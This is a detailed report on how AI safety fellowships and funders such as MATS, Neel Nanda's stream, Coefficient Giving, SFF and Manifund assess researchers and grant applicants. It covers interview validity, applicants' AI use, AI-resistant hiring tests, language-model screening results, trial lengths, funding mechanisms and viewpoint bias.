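Here *u* is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those hired. With an observed correlation of 0.30 and a *u* of 1.5, the adjusted correlation is 0.43. The adjustment makes sense if the employer used the test to choose people, but in many of the studies, researchers gave the test to existing employees hired in some other way. Sackett and colleagues argue that *u* is then usually close to 1, and that earlier reviews therefore adjusted these results far too much. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) reply in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale* that range restriction can be substantial in such studies too.

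The validity estimate for work samples fell mainly because Sackett and colleagues took it from a 2005 meta-analysis by Roth, Bobko and McFarland. That meta-analysis included newer studies and found a much weaker relation to job performance than the older work had.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to research. The studies usually measure performance by a supervisor's rating, often in jobs where the supervisor can soon see whether the work is good. A supervisor of researchers may have to wait years. Work samples also tend to test tasks with a known right answer, such as repairing a machine, but graders of a research proposal may barely agree on what makes it good. In the study by Hall and colleagues, interview ratings did not identify the most productive doctoral students, though those interviews may not have been structured.

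The advantage of structured interviews seems more likely to apply to research hiring than the exact numbers do. Asking everyone the same questions and scoring the answers separately removes some sources of error unrelated to the job, such as how much the interviewer enjoyed the conversation. Research interviewers can do this with little extra effort.

### When AI can do the test

Nanda strongly encourages applicants to use AI, because he wants to know how well they would do research with the tools they would have in the job. He has compiled a large file of papers, tutorials and code that they can give to a model. Applicants remain responsible for the quality of the result, and he rejects write-ups that read like careless AI output.

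MATS took the opposite approach for summer 2025, telling applicants not to use language models to write any part of an application. In the 2026 taste test, it labelled 24 people as having cheated by misusing AI tools. They scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the people who exceeded expectations, but streams ranked only 12% of them, compared with 47% of those who exceeded expectations. So the AI-assisted answers were good enough to earn top marks, and most of these people seem to have missed out on the benefit only because their AI use was detected. Others may have used AI without being noticed, in which case some of the highest grades are weak evidence about the applicant.

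This is a little surprising, because most models in the TASTE study did no better than guessing at predicting which proposals researchers would prefer. But a model can be poor at choosing between two similar proposals and still write a thorough assessment of one. If a rubric gives marks for each sensible consideration, a model that lists a dozen will score well without identifying which one matters.

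Detecting AI-written answers is also unreliable. MATS ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 37% of the 2,104 applicants it could check. Streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose explanation of their priorities among AI risks was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanation appeared entirely human. The analysis can't show whether reviewers disliked AI writing or weaker applicants used it more. MATS also warns of false positives, especially for non-native English speakers who use AI only for editing. It now recommends a more explicit policy.

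Polished prose is now much weaker evidence for or against an applicant. After reviewing more than 100 applications in a week, almost all of them polished with the AI model Claude, nielsrolf wrote in *nielsrolf's Shortform* that their style had little connection to their content.

*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, by Hume at Anthropic, is the most detailed account of redesigning a test. It describes a take-home test for performance engineers, who make AI systems run faster. Over 1,000 candidates have taken it since early 2024. They had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip and were allowed to use AI. Hume considers the test predictive because the top scorer in an early batch soon found a way around a bug that was blocking a launch, and several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees. These examples are encouraging, but he gives no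 figures for how well scores tracked performance overall.

By May 2025, more than half of candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude, and Claude Opus 4 beat almost everyone within the time limit. Hume found the point where that model began to struggle and started a new, two-hour version from there. Several months later, Claude Opus 4.5 passed the new version in under an hour and matched the best human score within two hours.

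Hume decided not to ban AI, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because people at Anthropic still contribute a lot while working with it. He also decided not to require candidates to beat Claude by a clear margin, because they typically spent half the time understanding the problem and would always be trying to catch up with the model. He based his first replacement test on a tricky problem from his own work, but Claude solved that too, probably because many engineers had written about similar problems.

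Hume finally settled on puzzles in a tiny, strange programming language that Claude had rarely if ever seen. Candidates get no debugging tools, and Hume treats deciding whether to build some as part of the test. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work. But the puzzles resemble the job much less than the original test did, which he regrets. Much of what the engineers now do, such as designing systems and working out how to verify that they are correct, is hard to test objectively in a few hours.

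Other teams have gone further. Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at Anthropic, stopped giving coding interviews, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) and Cawley's *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews* (2026). *A proposal* (2026) points out that the change applied to his own team and that many reports mistook it for company policy. It also notes that Canva, a design software company, replaced its computer science fundamentals interview in 2025 with one in which candidates must use AI.

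*A proposal* suggests giving junior engineers two AI models, one that plays a customer and one that writes the software, and seeing who works out what the customer needs. An alignment assessor could easily adapt this by having one model play a colleague with a vague worry, such as that a new safety filter "seems off", while another runs any experiment the candidate asks for. The candidate would have to work out what the colleague is worried about and decide which experiment is worth running, and the assessor would get a complete record of those decisions. Nobody seems to have tested the idea on researchers.

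A cheaper option is to allow AI in the take-home test and follow it with a 20-minute conversation. Dev, for instance, should be able to explain why he read the model's reasoning before training a probe, and what he would have done next if removing the rounding had made no difference. A candidate who let an AI model make the decisions can prepare an answer to the first question, since that choice is in the write-up, but will find the second harder to answer on the spot.

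## Selecting early-career researchers with little published work

Some applicants have no papers to discuss and no referee the assessor knows. A test or an interview gives them a few hours at most to show their judgment. Some programmes therefore admit more people than they can keep, watch them do research for several weeks, and then decide who stays.

MATS doesn't require experience in AI safety, but in practice applicants need some tangible research output, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS. For someone who has never had a research job, this output is probably a project done alone or on a course.

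### Nanda's research sprint

About 32 of the applicants who do well on Neel Nanda's 12-hour project first join a paid five-week online phase, and about eight of those go on to a 12-week in-person programme. Nanda used this design for the programme that began in January 2026, and *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives the same numbers for the next one.

The first three weeks are part-time. Participants read, go to talks and try small projects with one another, and they decide how to divide their time. They then work full time in pairs on a two-week research sprint, and Nanda chooses the final eight based mainly on the results. Those eight write papers in pairs and meet him for an hour and a half each week.

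A sprint gives each person about 80 hours, nearly seven times as long as the original project. Dev, the applicant who explained a model's arithmetic mistakes, may have picked a problem that happened to work out on the first try. In a sprint, his first idea might fail on the third day, and his partner might want to drop it while Dev wants to try a larger model. An assessor can then learn how long they carried on, what persuaded them to stop, and whether they tested the second idea sooner than the first. The five weeks also show how fast someone improves. Two applicants may submit equally good projects even though one has studied interpretability for a year and the other for a month.

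Nanda can't watch all of this, since he has more than thirty participants. Unless the pairs keep a dated record of their decisions, an assessor in his position will mostly see the finished project.

Working in pairs also makes it harder to tell whose judgment was good. Suppose a project's quality is the average of the two partners' abilities, with no luck involved. If people pair up at random, project quality correlates with each partner's ability at only 0.71, so even someone who graded every project perfectly would misjudge some individuals. If strong people tend to pair up, so that partners' abilities correlate at 0.5, the figure rises to 0.87, but an unknown newcomer may then end up with a weak partner. The small projects in the first three weeks should help, because participants can find out who is good before they commit to a partner.

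The format suits some people better than others. Someone with a full-time job needs at least two weeks off for the sprint. Most events run from 5pm to 8pm UK time, which is 2am to 5am in Tokyo in winter, though participants can do well without attending. Nanda warns that some people find the competition very stressful and that others do poorly without structure. Someone who would do excellent research with a manager and a clear plan may therefore look weak in the sprint.

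About three-quarters of participants don't reach the final stage, so what they gain from the first one matters. The median participant rated the five weeks as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. In the summer 2025 round, five of those who didn't advance found other MATS mentors through taking part, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. A second assessor can also use the sprint to judge candidates. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's now at Anthropic, plans to interview sprint participants whom Nanda doesn't take, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*.

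### How long a trial should last

Some hiring managers told MATS that three months was too short to judge a researcher's independence, but others proposed four-week trials solely to decide whom to hire. Candidates would produce less research, but MATS reports that employers could screen four to five times as many. The shorter trial would only triple the number, so these employers presumably also expected to supervise each candidate less.

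Fellowships have mostly become longer. In 2023, MATS said it offered a four-month extension partly because promising researchers were hard to recognise during its two-month main programme. Extensions in Nanda's stream now last from three to twelve months. MATS accepts roughly 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension, so this step filters out few applicants, but extensions give employers more work to look at. In *Owain Evans*, Evans recommended the six-month Astra fellowship to people who wanted to join his research group, Truthful AI, and expected to hire some of the fellows. MATS has also launched a residency of 6 to 24 months, which its announcement describes as support for ambitious research rather than as a test for a job.

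An employer with one job to fill might be able to watch four people for 12 weeks or 16 people for four weeks. Suppose the long trial's results correlate at 0.60 with how good the candidates really are. If shortening a trial reduces its accuracy in the same way as shortening a test, the correlation for the four-week trial is about 0.40. By this rough calculation, the best performer in the long trial would be 0.62 standard deviations better than the average candidate, and the best performer in the short trial would be 0.70 better.

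The short trial is slightly better, but only if the 12 extra candidates are as promising as the first four. They usually won't be if the employer has already ranked the applicants. The short trial is also worse if its correlation is below 0.35, which is quite possible if independence takes months to show. And it is harder on the candidates overall, because 15 people would give up a month without getting the job, and some good candidates can't leave a job or move country for a one-in-sixteen chance.

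The complaint about three-month fellowships may be as much about supervision as time. A fellow who gets good weekly advice from a mentor could look independent for a year. Two weeks with little guidance, as in Nanda's sprint, might reveal more than another three months of weekly meetings. A mentor could get similar evidence by not suggesting next steps in a fellowship's last month.

Nanda gives many people a short trial and a few a long one. He spends six hours a week meeting with four pairs. Meeting as long with each of the 16 pairs in the online phase would take 24 hours a week, so he can screen that many people only because they mostly manage themselves.

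### Screening by language model

Mentors can't carefully read 2,203 applications, let alone run a sprint for every applicant. For summer 2026, a language model screened applications at the first stage and also recommended whether particular streams should advance or reject each applicant. Mentors saw these recommendations but made their own decisions.

MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares 9,143 LLM recommendations with the actual decisions in 46 streams. Each recommendation covers one application to one stream, so someone who applied to ten streams can appear ten times.

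| Model's recommendation | Applications | Ranked by that stream | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Lean reject | 801 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Strong reject | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Mentors agreed with more than 99% of the model's rejections, but rejecting 803 applications at random would have matched the mentors 97% of the time, because streams ranked only 2.8% of all these applications. The model's rejections included six applications that mentors ranked, compared with about 23 expected from random rejection. The model seems to have recognised some poor matches, although mentors may also have paid less attention to applicants it had rejected.

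Its positive recommendations were much less useful. It recommended advancing 91% of the applications, and streams ranked 3.0% of those, barely more than the 2.8% for the whole group. Some of this was unavoidable because streams ranked so few applicants. Lee Sharkey's stream received 396 of these applications and ranked five, so even a list of the best 50 would have consisted mostly of people the stream didn't rank. "Strong advance" was somewhat informative, since streams ranked those applications about twice as often as average.

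The overall figures may be misleading for unusual candidates. All six mistaken rejections came from three streams, including three from Jeff Alstott's. That stream ranked three of the 11 applicants the model had rejected (27%) and 22 of the 152 it had recommended (14%). These numbers are tiny, but they are no reason to trust the model's rejections in that stream. The model recommended all 80 applicants to Richard Ngo's stream, of whom he ranked 13, so it did not help him decide whom to reject.

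The table includes only applicants who reached mentors, which is a larger gap in the evidence. MATS screened out 212 people at the first stage and another 1,187 at the second, so mentors never assessed them. If mentors would have ranked just 3% of the 1,187, MATS missed about 36 people. At that rate, sending mentors a random 100 of those applications would give a 95% chance of finding at least one person they would have ranked.

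Applicants whose evidence doesn't fit the rubric are most at risk. For example, a philosopher with no code and several excellent essays on how AI agents might bargain would do badly on the technical part of the empirical track's composite score, but could apply to the theory track instead. Applicants who chose the theory track weren't at an obvious disadvantage. MATS reports that streams ranked 75 of 687 (11%) of them, compared with 147 of 1,683 (9%) on the empirical track, though many people chose both.

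Routes that bypass the composite also help. Outside Nanda's separate process, 118 empirical applicants reached mentors because the model recommended them for particular streams. Streams ranked 13 of them (11%), compared with 19% of all empirical applicants who reached mentors. MATS proposes making this route more selective. That would save mentors some reading, but it could also remove some of the 13, and a second route matters most for people with one unusual strength.

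### Whether to select for execution or taste

Longer trials and better screening help only if a programme knows what it is looking for. In a 2025 online discussion, Kidd wrote that a growing number of MATS mentors care mainly about how well fellows carry out research, usually in machine learning, and less about their knowledge of AI safety strategy. He added that most of the technical mentors Oliver Habryka admires seem to think people can learn strategy and research taste on the job.

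Mentors have a good practical reason to prefer applicants who already work fast. Conmy enjoys being closely involved in projects and finds it easier to steer them than to teach someone from scratch to work fast. Nanda describes his role partly as lending fellows his research taste. In an hour a week, a mentor can stop a fellow from spending the other 39 hours on a pointless experiment, but can't do 39 hours of coding for them.

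Other assessors have wanted much the same. MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt* calls for strong engineers or talented researchers who can start immediately and iterate quickly. In a 2024 study of hiring needs, yams, Jones and colleagues found that safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted experienced "Iterators", people who develop existing research directions, because they had a large backlog of experiments to run.

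But what suits a mentor's project may not suit the field. A fellow who relies on a mentor's taste for three months has to manage without it afterwards, and many employers want people who need little supervision. Habryka agrees that people can often learn taste on the job, but he objects to recruiting people who don't care deeply about existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. He also thinks good researchers often don't know what matters most for the field as a whole, so fellows may not learn it even from excellent mentors. He expects large employers to push training programmes towards producing people who carry out other people's plans, when the field also needs people who can lead.

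A person can care a great deal about the risk and still design useless experiments, so caring is different from having taste. The argument for selecting people who care is that a training programme has little control over what its former fellows do, and someone indifferent to the risk may take the best-paid job. In a related discussion, one participant replied that people can build good tools for alignment research out of curiosity or pride in their work, and argued that execution is the bottleneck because most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can pursue. Others answered that senior researchers have long had more ideas than time, and that ideas likely to solve alignment are still scarce.

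A participant in that discussion also argued for accepting a more varied group of candidates. Early MATS fellows, chosen more for their interest in a niche subject, may have been worse on average than those later chosen for coding skill, but also more varied. Suppose the early group's research ability averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, while the later group's averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. About 2.3% of the early group would score above 3, compared with 0.6% of the later one. If a few exceptional people do most of the important work, the early group would be the better one to select despite its lower average. The participant called this mostly armchair reasoning, and the result depends on how much the groups differ in spread.

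Another MATS mentor, apparently Richard Ngo, disagreed with both Kidd and Habryka. He prefers technical researchers who badly want to understand how intelligence works to ones chosen for caring about existential risk. He found most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session shallow. During a 2017 internship, he spent three months mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety. He produced only some blog posts, but he believes the experience helped him think more deeply afterwards. Fellows now have a strong incentive to avoid this, because a finished paper helps their careers more. For his latest cohort, he therefore chose people who seemed happy to think for the whole programme without pressure to produce anything legible.

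Ngo's stated criteria fit that aim. MATS's *Richard Ngo* lists no required qualifications. It says he looks for very clear and curious thinking, which applicants might show through blog posts or creative projects, and suggests that the best candidates will have something interesting to say about his existing work. MATS listed clarity of reasoning as his main criterion for summer 2026.

A fellowship like this might develop taste that writing a paper in three months would not, but it gives the next assessor almost nothing to read. Ngo could tell an employer which questions a fellow abandoned and why. An employer who doesn't know Ngo would find it hard to know whether the fellow had thought deeply or very little. Regular notes would help, even a page every two weeks on what the fellow now believes and what changed their mind.

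Advances in AI may weaken the case for selecting on execution. The organisations in the MATS interviews still mostly wanted Iterators, but most of the technical ones expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. They had already noticed that senior engineers get more out of AI tools, because they spot and correct badly designed code that juniors often accept and someone later has to rewrite. Kidd also thinks mentors may start to value strategic knowledge more. These are forecasts, and MATS hasn't formally checked how accurate those in its 2024 study were.

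If the forecasts are right, they also undermine the assumption that people can learn taste on the job, because employers expect to cut the junior jobs where they would have learned it. Programmes would then have to select for taste earlier or teach it deliberately. Short trials might at least reveal it better. If AI tools let Dev run five experiments a day instead of one, an assessor could judge him on many more decisions about what to try next during a two-week sprint.

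## How funders judge the people behind grant applications

A funder may commit a year's money after two phone calls and a few references, then hear nothing until a progress report arrives. If the researcher is running uninformative experiments, the funder usually can't talk to them the next day or move them to another project, as a manager could. The funder also has to judge a plan along with a person, and one may be much better than the other.

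Si and colleagues found that a written plan is fairly weak evidence, but a funder can at least ask for changes to it before paying.

### From application to decision

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) describes two and a half years of making AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving. The grantmaker reads each proposal, investigates, and writes a recommendation if it seems worth funding. Senior staff then decide. Hazell thinks a good grantmaker judges both whether the project makes sense on paper and whether this particular person or team will pull it off.

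Suppose Clara, whose first lie detector failed on short stories, asks for $90,000 to spend a year testing whether a better version still works on models trained to evade it. The investigator has to decide whether the answer would change what anyone does. The investigator might then ask Clara what she would try first and what would make her give up, and ask her old supervisor how much guidance she needed.

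The investigator can also propose a different grant. Hazell lists options such as changing the budget or length of the grant, suggesting a hire, and making the second half of the money conditional on milestones.

Conditional payment is the closest most funders get to supervision, but a badly chosen condition discourages good judgment. If Clara gets the last $60,000 only when her detector works, she has a reason to keep repairing a method she should drop. If the payment instead depends on a clear answer about whether the detector works and a sensible plan for what to do next, the investigator sees her make a real decision before handing over most of the money.

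The person who approves the grant may never speak to Clara. Hazell says a grant can seem obviously good to someone who has spent months in an area, but not to a chief executive with many other responsibilities. Part of the investigator's job is therefore to argue for good applicants inside the organisation, and Clara could be turned down because of a poor memo.

Investigators often have little time, so they depend heavily on what they already know. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was making about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff, or roughly 12 hours per grant, and some of those hours went to applications it rejected. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Zhang (2023) argued that the fund's next chair should have deep technical knowledge, especially of alignment. He thought that people who fund a new field well are usually quite good in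 that field themselves, even if they aren't its best scientists.

### When a funder raises the applicant's ambitions

Jason Gross asked Coefficient Giving for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on its technical AI safety team, talked to him several times and encouraged him to make grander plans. Mendel eventually gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to start something ambitious in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what it should. They founded a company called Theorem, and they say they would have been very unlikely to be so ambitious without the grant.

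Mendel made that decision after getting to know the applicants by watching their plans develop over several conversations. Scoring the original request could not have led to it. A $10,000 experiment needs a reasonable design and someone competent to run it, but a $1 million grant for a project that didn't exist yet depends almost entirely on the people.

The case also shows how a funder's taste can shape a project that outsiders later credit to the researchers. An applicant who needs money has good reason to like a grantmaker's suggestions, and Hazell warns that a careless email from a grantmaker can influence an applicant more than intended. Clara's enthusiasm for an investigator's idea is therefore poor evidence that she thinks it is good. She would reveal more about her judgment by turning part of it down and explaining why.

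A grantmaker chose to publicise the example of Theorem while recruiting colleagues. Nobody seems to have published how often such encouragement leads people to attempt something too big for them.

### Three ways to decide whose taste counts

Funders differ in who judges applicants and in what happens when two assessors disagree. The sums below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), except those for Manifund's own regranting programme, which come from its *Regranting in 2026*.

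| Funder | Whose taste decides | If assessors disagree | Grants in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | A staff investigator, with senior approval | Senior staff settle it | $409 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Temporary recommenders, weighted by the funder | Each directs a share of the money | $35 million |
| Manifund regranting | One regrantor with a personal budget | One yes is enough | $2 million |

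Coefficient Giving has 43 grant staff on AI-focused teams and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026. It finds most grants through its own research, and some alignment researchers complain that few of its investigators share their technical views. It still takes applications for things like training programmes and events, but it has closed its open call for AI governance projects. In September 2026 it moved its career-change grants to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. An unknown researcher who wants a small grant now mostly has to apply elsewhere.

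The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) hires recommenders for a single round. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that each recommender draws a curve for every application they want to fund, showing how valuable each extra dollar would be. A recommender might rate Clara's first $50,000 highly, the next $40,000 half as highly, and anything beyond that at zero. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much to trust each one. Software then calculates the grants, which the funder can adjust.

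This arrangement lets a minority fund something that a committee would reject. The Long-Term Future Fund used to average its managers' scores, on a scale from −5 to +5, and at one point required an average of 2.9. An application with scores of 5, 5, 1 and −1 would average 2.5 and fail, even though two managers gave it the top score. In SFF's system, those two could have funded it from their shares.

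In 2025, one group of SFF recommenders directed $1,561,000 to MIRI, another directed $46,000 and a third nothing. The groups probably disagreed less than these figures suggest, because once one group has covered most of an organisation's needs, the others have less reason to fund it.

The recommenders have very little time for each person. One of the 2026 recommenders writes in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the organisers expected 30 hours of work and asked for a first look at 150 to 200 applications in one hour, or about 20 seconds each. The same recommender reports that they probably read no application in full and that most recommenders had never done the job before. SFF's organisers replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and divided up the closer investigations. Even so, 30 hours for 50 applications is 36 minutes each. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender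 four times and already knew many of the applicants, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he sometimes spends several times the official 30 hours and still feels short of time.

The 2026 round also showed that the recommenders' decisions aren't final. According to Manifund, the company that runs SFF's process declined to handle some grants that recommenders had supported. It also asked a panel of outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. In October, SFF withdrew its recommendation to fund John Wentworth, citing public statements that it found objectionable. A funder may therefore withdraw support from a researcher for reasons unrelated to research taste.

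Oliver Habryka launched a similar system, Lightcone Commons, in July 2026. Its first round had 15 evaluators and was expected to grant about $45 million, but no results had been published by 1 November. *Lightcone Commons* asks evaluators to write about their taste and strategy so that funders can decide whom to follow. Nobody can veto another funder's grant, and evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, which pays for careful work but also gives them a reason to please funders.

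Manifund, an online platform for charitable projects, gives individuals called regrantors their own budgets to award as grants. It had 13 regrantors in 2025 and has proposed starting budgets of about $100,000 each for 2026. It looks for people with "good taste in projects and people" and keeps a veto, but says it expects to defer to them often. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because they know a few promising researchers whom the professional has never met. This seems plausible for the first few grants, but a regrantor who runs out of promising acquaintances has to assess strangers, as other funders do.

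Regrantors can make grants alone, but they sometimes rely on each other's judgment. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* describes how Evan Hubinger backed Timaeus, a new research group, and how Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd then added money because of his endorsement. Their combined support was therefore closer to one independent judgment of Timaeus than to three.

### What became of the Long-Term Future Fund

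The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, announced in August 2026 that it was closing. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, writes that he and the other managers had other work they considered more valuable, and that some of the grants he most wanted to make caused legal difficulties for the fund's parent organisation.

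Parikh also doubts that full-time grantmaking is good for judgment. Grantmakers spend little time doing technical work or building organisations, so they rarely develop enough understanding to back a promising idea that others look down on. The fund had therefore relied mostly on part-time grantmakers who spent the rest of their week doing the kind of work they funded.

The fund chose not to pass on its name because its record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. About $2.8 million of its remaining money will go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and the other $0.9 million or so will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head. EA Funds, which runs the successor, says it will take applications at any time and usually make grants below $150,000. It has agreed to an outside evaluation in early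 2027, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

### The shortage of grantmakers and the cost of looking closely

In March 2026 Hazell roughly estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating AI safety grants full-time. Together they had directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expected them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026. He had regularly seen proposals that might have deserved funding wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to evaluate them.

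Luke Muehlhauser, who leads an AI team at Coefficient Giving, made the same case in May in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He expected each new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in their first year. His organisation had extended its deadline because too few people had applied, yet it received over 1,500 applications, according to a rejection email that an applicant later posted.

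These facts are compatible if very few applicants met the funder's standard. Muehlhauser says that hiring rounds often end with fewer hires than planned, partly because managers have little time to supervise weaker candidates. A funder choosing grantmakers has much the same problem as a grantmaker choosing researchers, and it may be turning away people with good judgment because it can't recognise them.

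The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes been an SFF recommender, questioned whether so much investigation was necessary. He named five established organisations, including MATS, that he thought could use an extra $10 million. SFF's temporary recommenders give millions to such organisations after a month or two. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if that works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

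Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap because it wants money from other sources, because its next project is less valuable than the alternatives, or because Coefficient Giving has recently funded it or has it in a queue. He added that his team would probably spend most of any new staff time working out what the field lacks and finding people to start it, which takes far longer than answering applications.

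Quick decisions about familiar organisations would shorten the queue, which supports Alexander's point. But his argument is weaker for an unknown researcher, because a quick decision is risky without a public record.

An invented example shows when a closer look is worth the time. Each grant costs $100,000, and half of all applications would produce work worth $200,000, while the other half would produce nothing. A funder who spends five hours on an application judges correctly which kind it is 70% of the time, and one who spends 50 hours does so 90% of the time.

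| With 500 hours available | Quick look | Deep investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Applications judged | 100 | 10 |
| Good grants made | 35 | 4.5 |
| Bad grants made | 15 | 0.5 |
| Value minus cost | $2 million | $400,000 |

Quick looks do five times as well as deep investigations here because hours are scarce and applications are plentiful. With only ten applications to judge, quick looks would produce $200,000 and deep investigations would do better. Deep investigations would also do better if each bad grant did more than about $110,000 of harm beyond the wasted money.

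Muehlhauser's account suggests that good applications are scarce in the areas he most wants to fund. That is a reason to seek people out, but only if the search works, and Aaron Scher, replying to him, wanted much more evidence that it does. Hazell said in June that AI safety funders seemed to be investigating less rigorously than a year earlier, so practice may already be moving towards Alexander's view.

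### The dispute over written rubrics

The head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, argued in 2025 that the major AI safety funders judged most AI governance grants informally. Several had turned the group down, and it had run out of money. The funders' rejection emails gave no scores and little explanation. Coefficient Giving had published six considerations, including track record and strategic judgment, but its rejection seemed to address three at most.

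One person who had run grant competitions for homelessness services wanted AI safety funders to publish a similar scoring system. In his competitions, applicants could see in advance how many points each achievement would earn. Independent judges scored the parts that couldn't be counted, and everyone saw the results. Under his proposal, AI safety grantmakers could still overrule the points if they wrote down why.

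He had an obvious stake in the matter, but he sent the criticism to the five largest institutional funders before publishing it, and he says none of their corrections affected his main point. He has strong evidence of what funders told applicants, but weaker evidence of what they wrote down privately. In any case, the evidence on structured interviews is a reason for funders to use some structure when they judge applicants.

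Scoring by points can badly undervalue unusual research, however, even if everyone scores honestly. A rubric might give up to five points each for importance, track record, clarity of plan and cost. A competent extension of existing work scores 4 on each, for a total of 16. A strange theoretical project by a newcomer scores 5, 1, 2 and 4, for a total of 12. If the strange project has a 10% chance of opening up a new area, it may still be the better grant. EA Funds expects most of its early grants to return little or nothing and a few successes to make up for the rest. It also expects some of its best grants to be for things it wouldn't have known to ask for, which couldn't be listed in a rubric in advance.

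This is a good argument against adding up points and applying a cut-off, but not against writing the judgment down. An investigator could estimate the odds and the payoff separately, as in the earlier choice between a risky project and a safe one. The numbers would be guesses, and at least one Long-Term Future Fund manager who once favoured such estimates came to think they were too difficult. But a funder could use written guesses to check later whether an investigator's long shots succeed as often as predicted.

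### Publishing projects for other people to run

Applicants usually have to notice what the field lacks, design a project to supply it, and show that they are the right person to run it. Someone who is excellent at the third may never get a grant because they are poor at the first two. One proposal is for funders to publish fully designed projects and judge only whether an applicant can carry one out.

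Some organisations already separate proposing a project from running it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes. If the author doesn't want to run the project, the institute helps find someone who does. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving began Project Tailwind, which lists organisations the funder wants to exist and invites founders to start them, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

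Publishing a list of projects for applicants to run gives whoever writes the list a great deal of influence over what people work on. It should work best where the plan is likely to stay the same, as it might for a training programme. In research, an early result often makes the original plan obsolete. If Dev applied to run an interpretability project from the list, his proposal wouldn't show the funder whether he could find a good problem himself. The funder would also still need to know what he would do if the first experiment failed.

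## When assessors mistake agreement for good judgment

Suppose a funder asks Dev what he would do if his first experiment failed, and he says he would stop studying the model's internals and just read its written reasoning. The funder would have done the opposite. Finding out which plan is better might take a year, so the funder has little to compare Dev's answer with except their own. If they mark him down, it may be because he showed poor judgment or only because he disagrees with them.

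Viewpoint bias means rating work or people higher for matching the assessor's opinions. Assessors find it hard to notice in themselves because a proposal that fits their beliefs looks like a good one.

Still, it often makes sense for assessors to use their own opinions as a standard. Someone who has worked on a subject for ten years has usually learned something about which ideas fail, so a candidate who independently reaches the same conclusions is more likely than average to be right. An assessor who ignored their own views about which research is promising would have to rely on credentials and fluency, which are probably worse guides.

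### How much agreement is worth

How strongly agreement indicates good taste depends on how often the assessor is right. Suppose a contested question has two possible answers. Candidates with good taste choose the right one 80% of the time and candidates with poor taste 50% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the assessor's. An assessor who is right 90% of the time agrees with a good candidate when both are right (0.8 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1), which happens 74% of the time. The assessor agrees with a poor candidate 50% of the time. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that a candidate has good taste by 0.74/0.50, or 1.48.

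For an assessor who is right with probability *a*, the general formulas are:

multiplier for agreement = 0.4 + 1.2*a*

multiplier for disagreement = 1.6 − 1.2*a*

The last two columns below start from a 10% chance that the candidate has good taste.

| How often the assessor is right | Multiplier if they agree | Multiplier if they disagree | Chance after agreement | Chance after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
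| 100% | 1.60 | 0.40 | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 1.48 | 0.52 | 14% | 5% |
| 60% | 1.12 | 0.88 | 11% | 9% |
| 50% (guessing) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10% | 10% |

With an excellent assessor, agreement on one question is modest evidence of good taste, and disagreement nearly halves the odds of it. With an assessor who is right 60% of the time, neither is much evidence. The 60% row may be the realistic one for quick reactions to proposals, since first impressions in the TASTE study suggested an accuracy of about 62%.

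Assessors rarely know how often they are right, and the error from misjudging this grows with the number of questions. If a candidate agrees with an assessor on five separate questions, the chance that the candidate has good taste rises from 10% to 44% when the assessor is right 90% of the time, but only to 16% when the assessor is right 60% of the time. An assessor who wrongly believes they are right 90% of the time will be far too impressed by the agreement.

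The five answers may also all come from a single belief. Someone who thinks today's language models are a good guide to future dangerous systems will probably prefer experiments to theory, short projects to long ones, and work on current models to work on imagined ones. A candidate who shares that belief with the assessor may agree about everything else too, and the assessor should count this as closer to one agreement than five.

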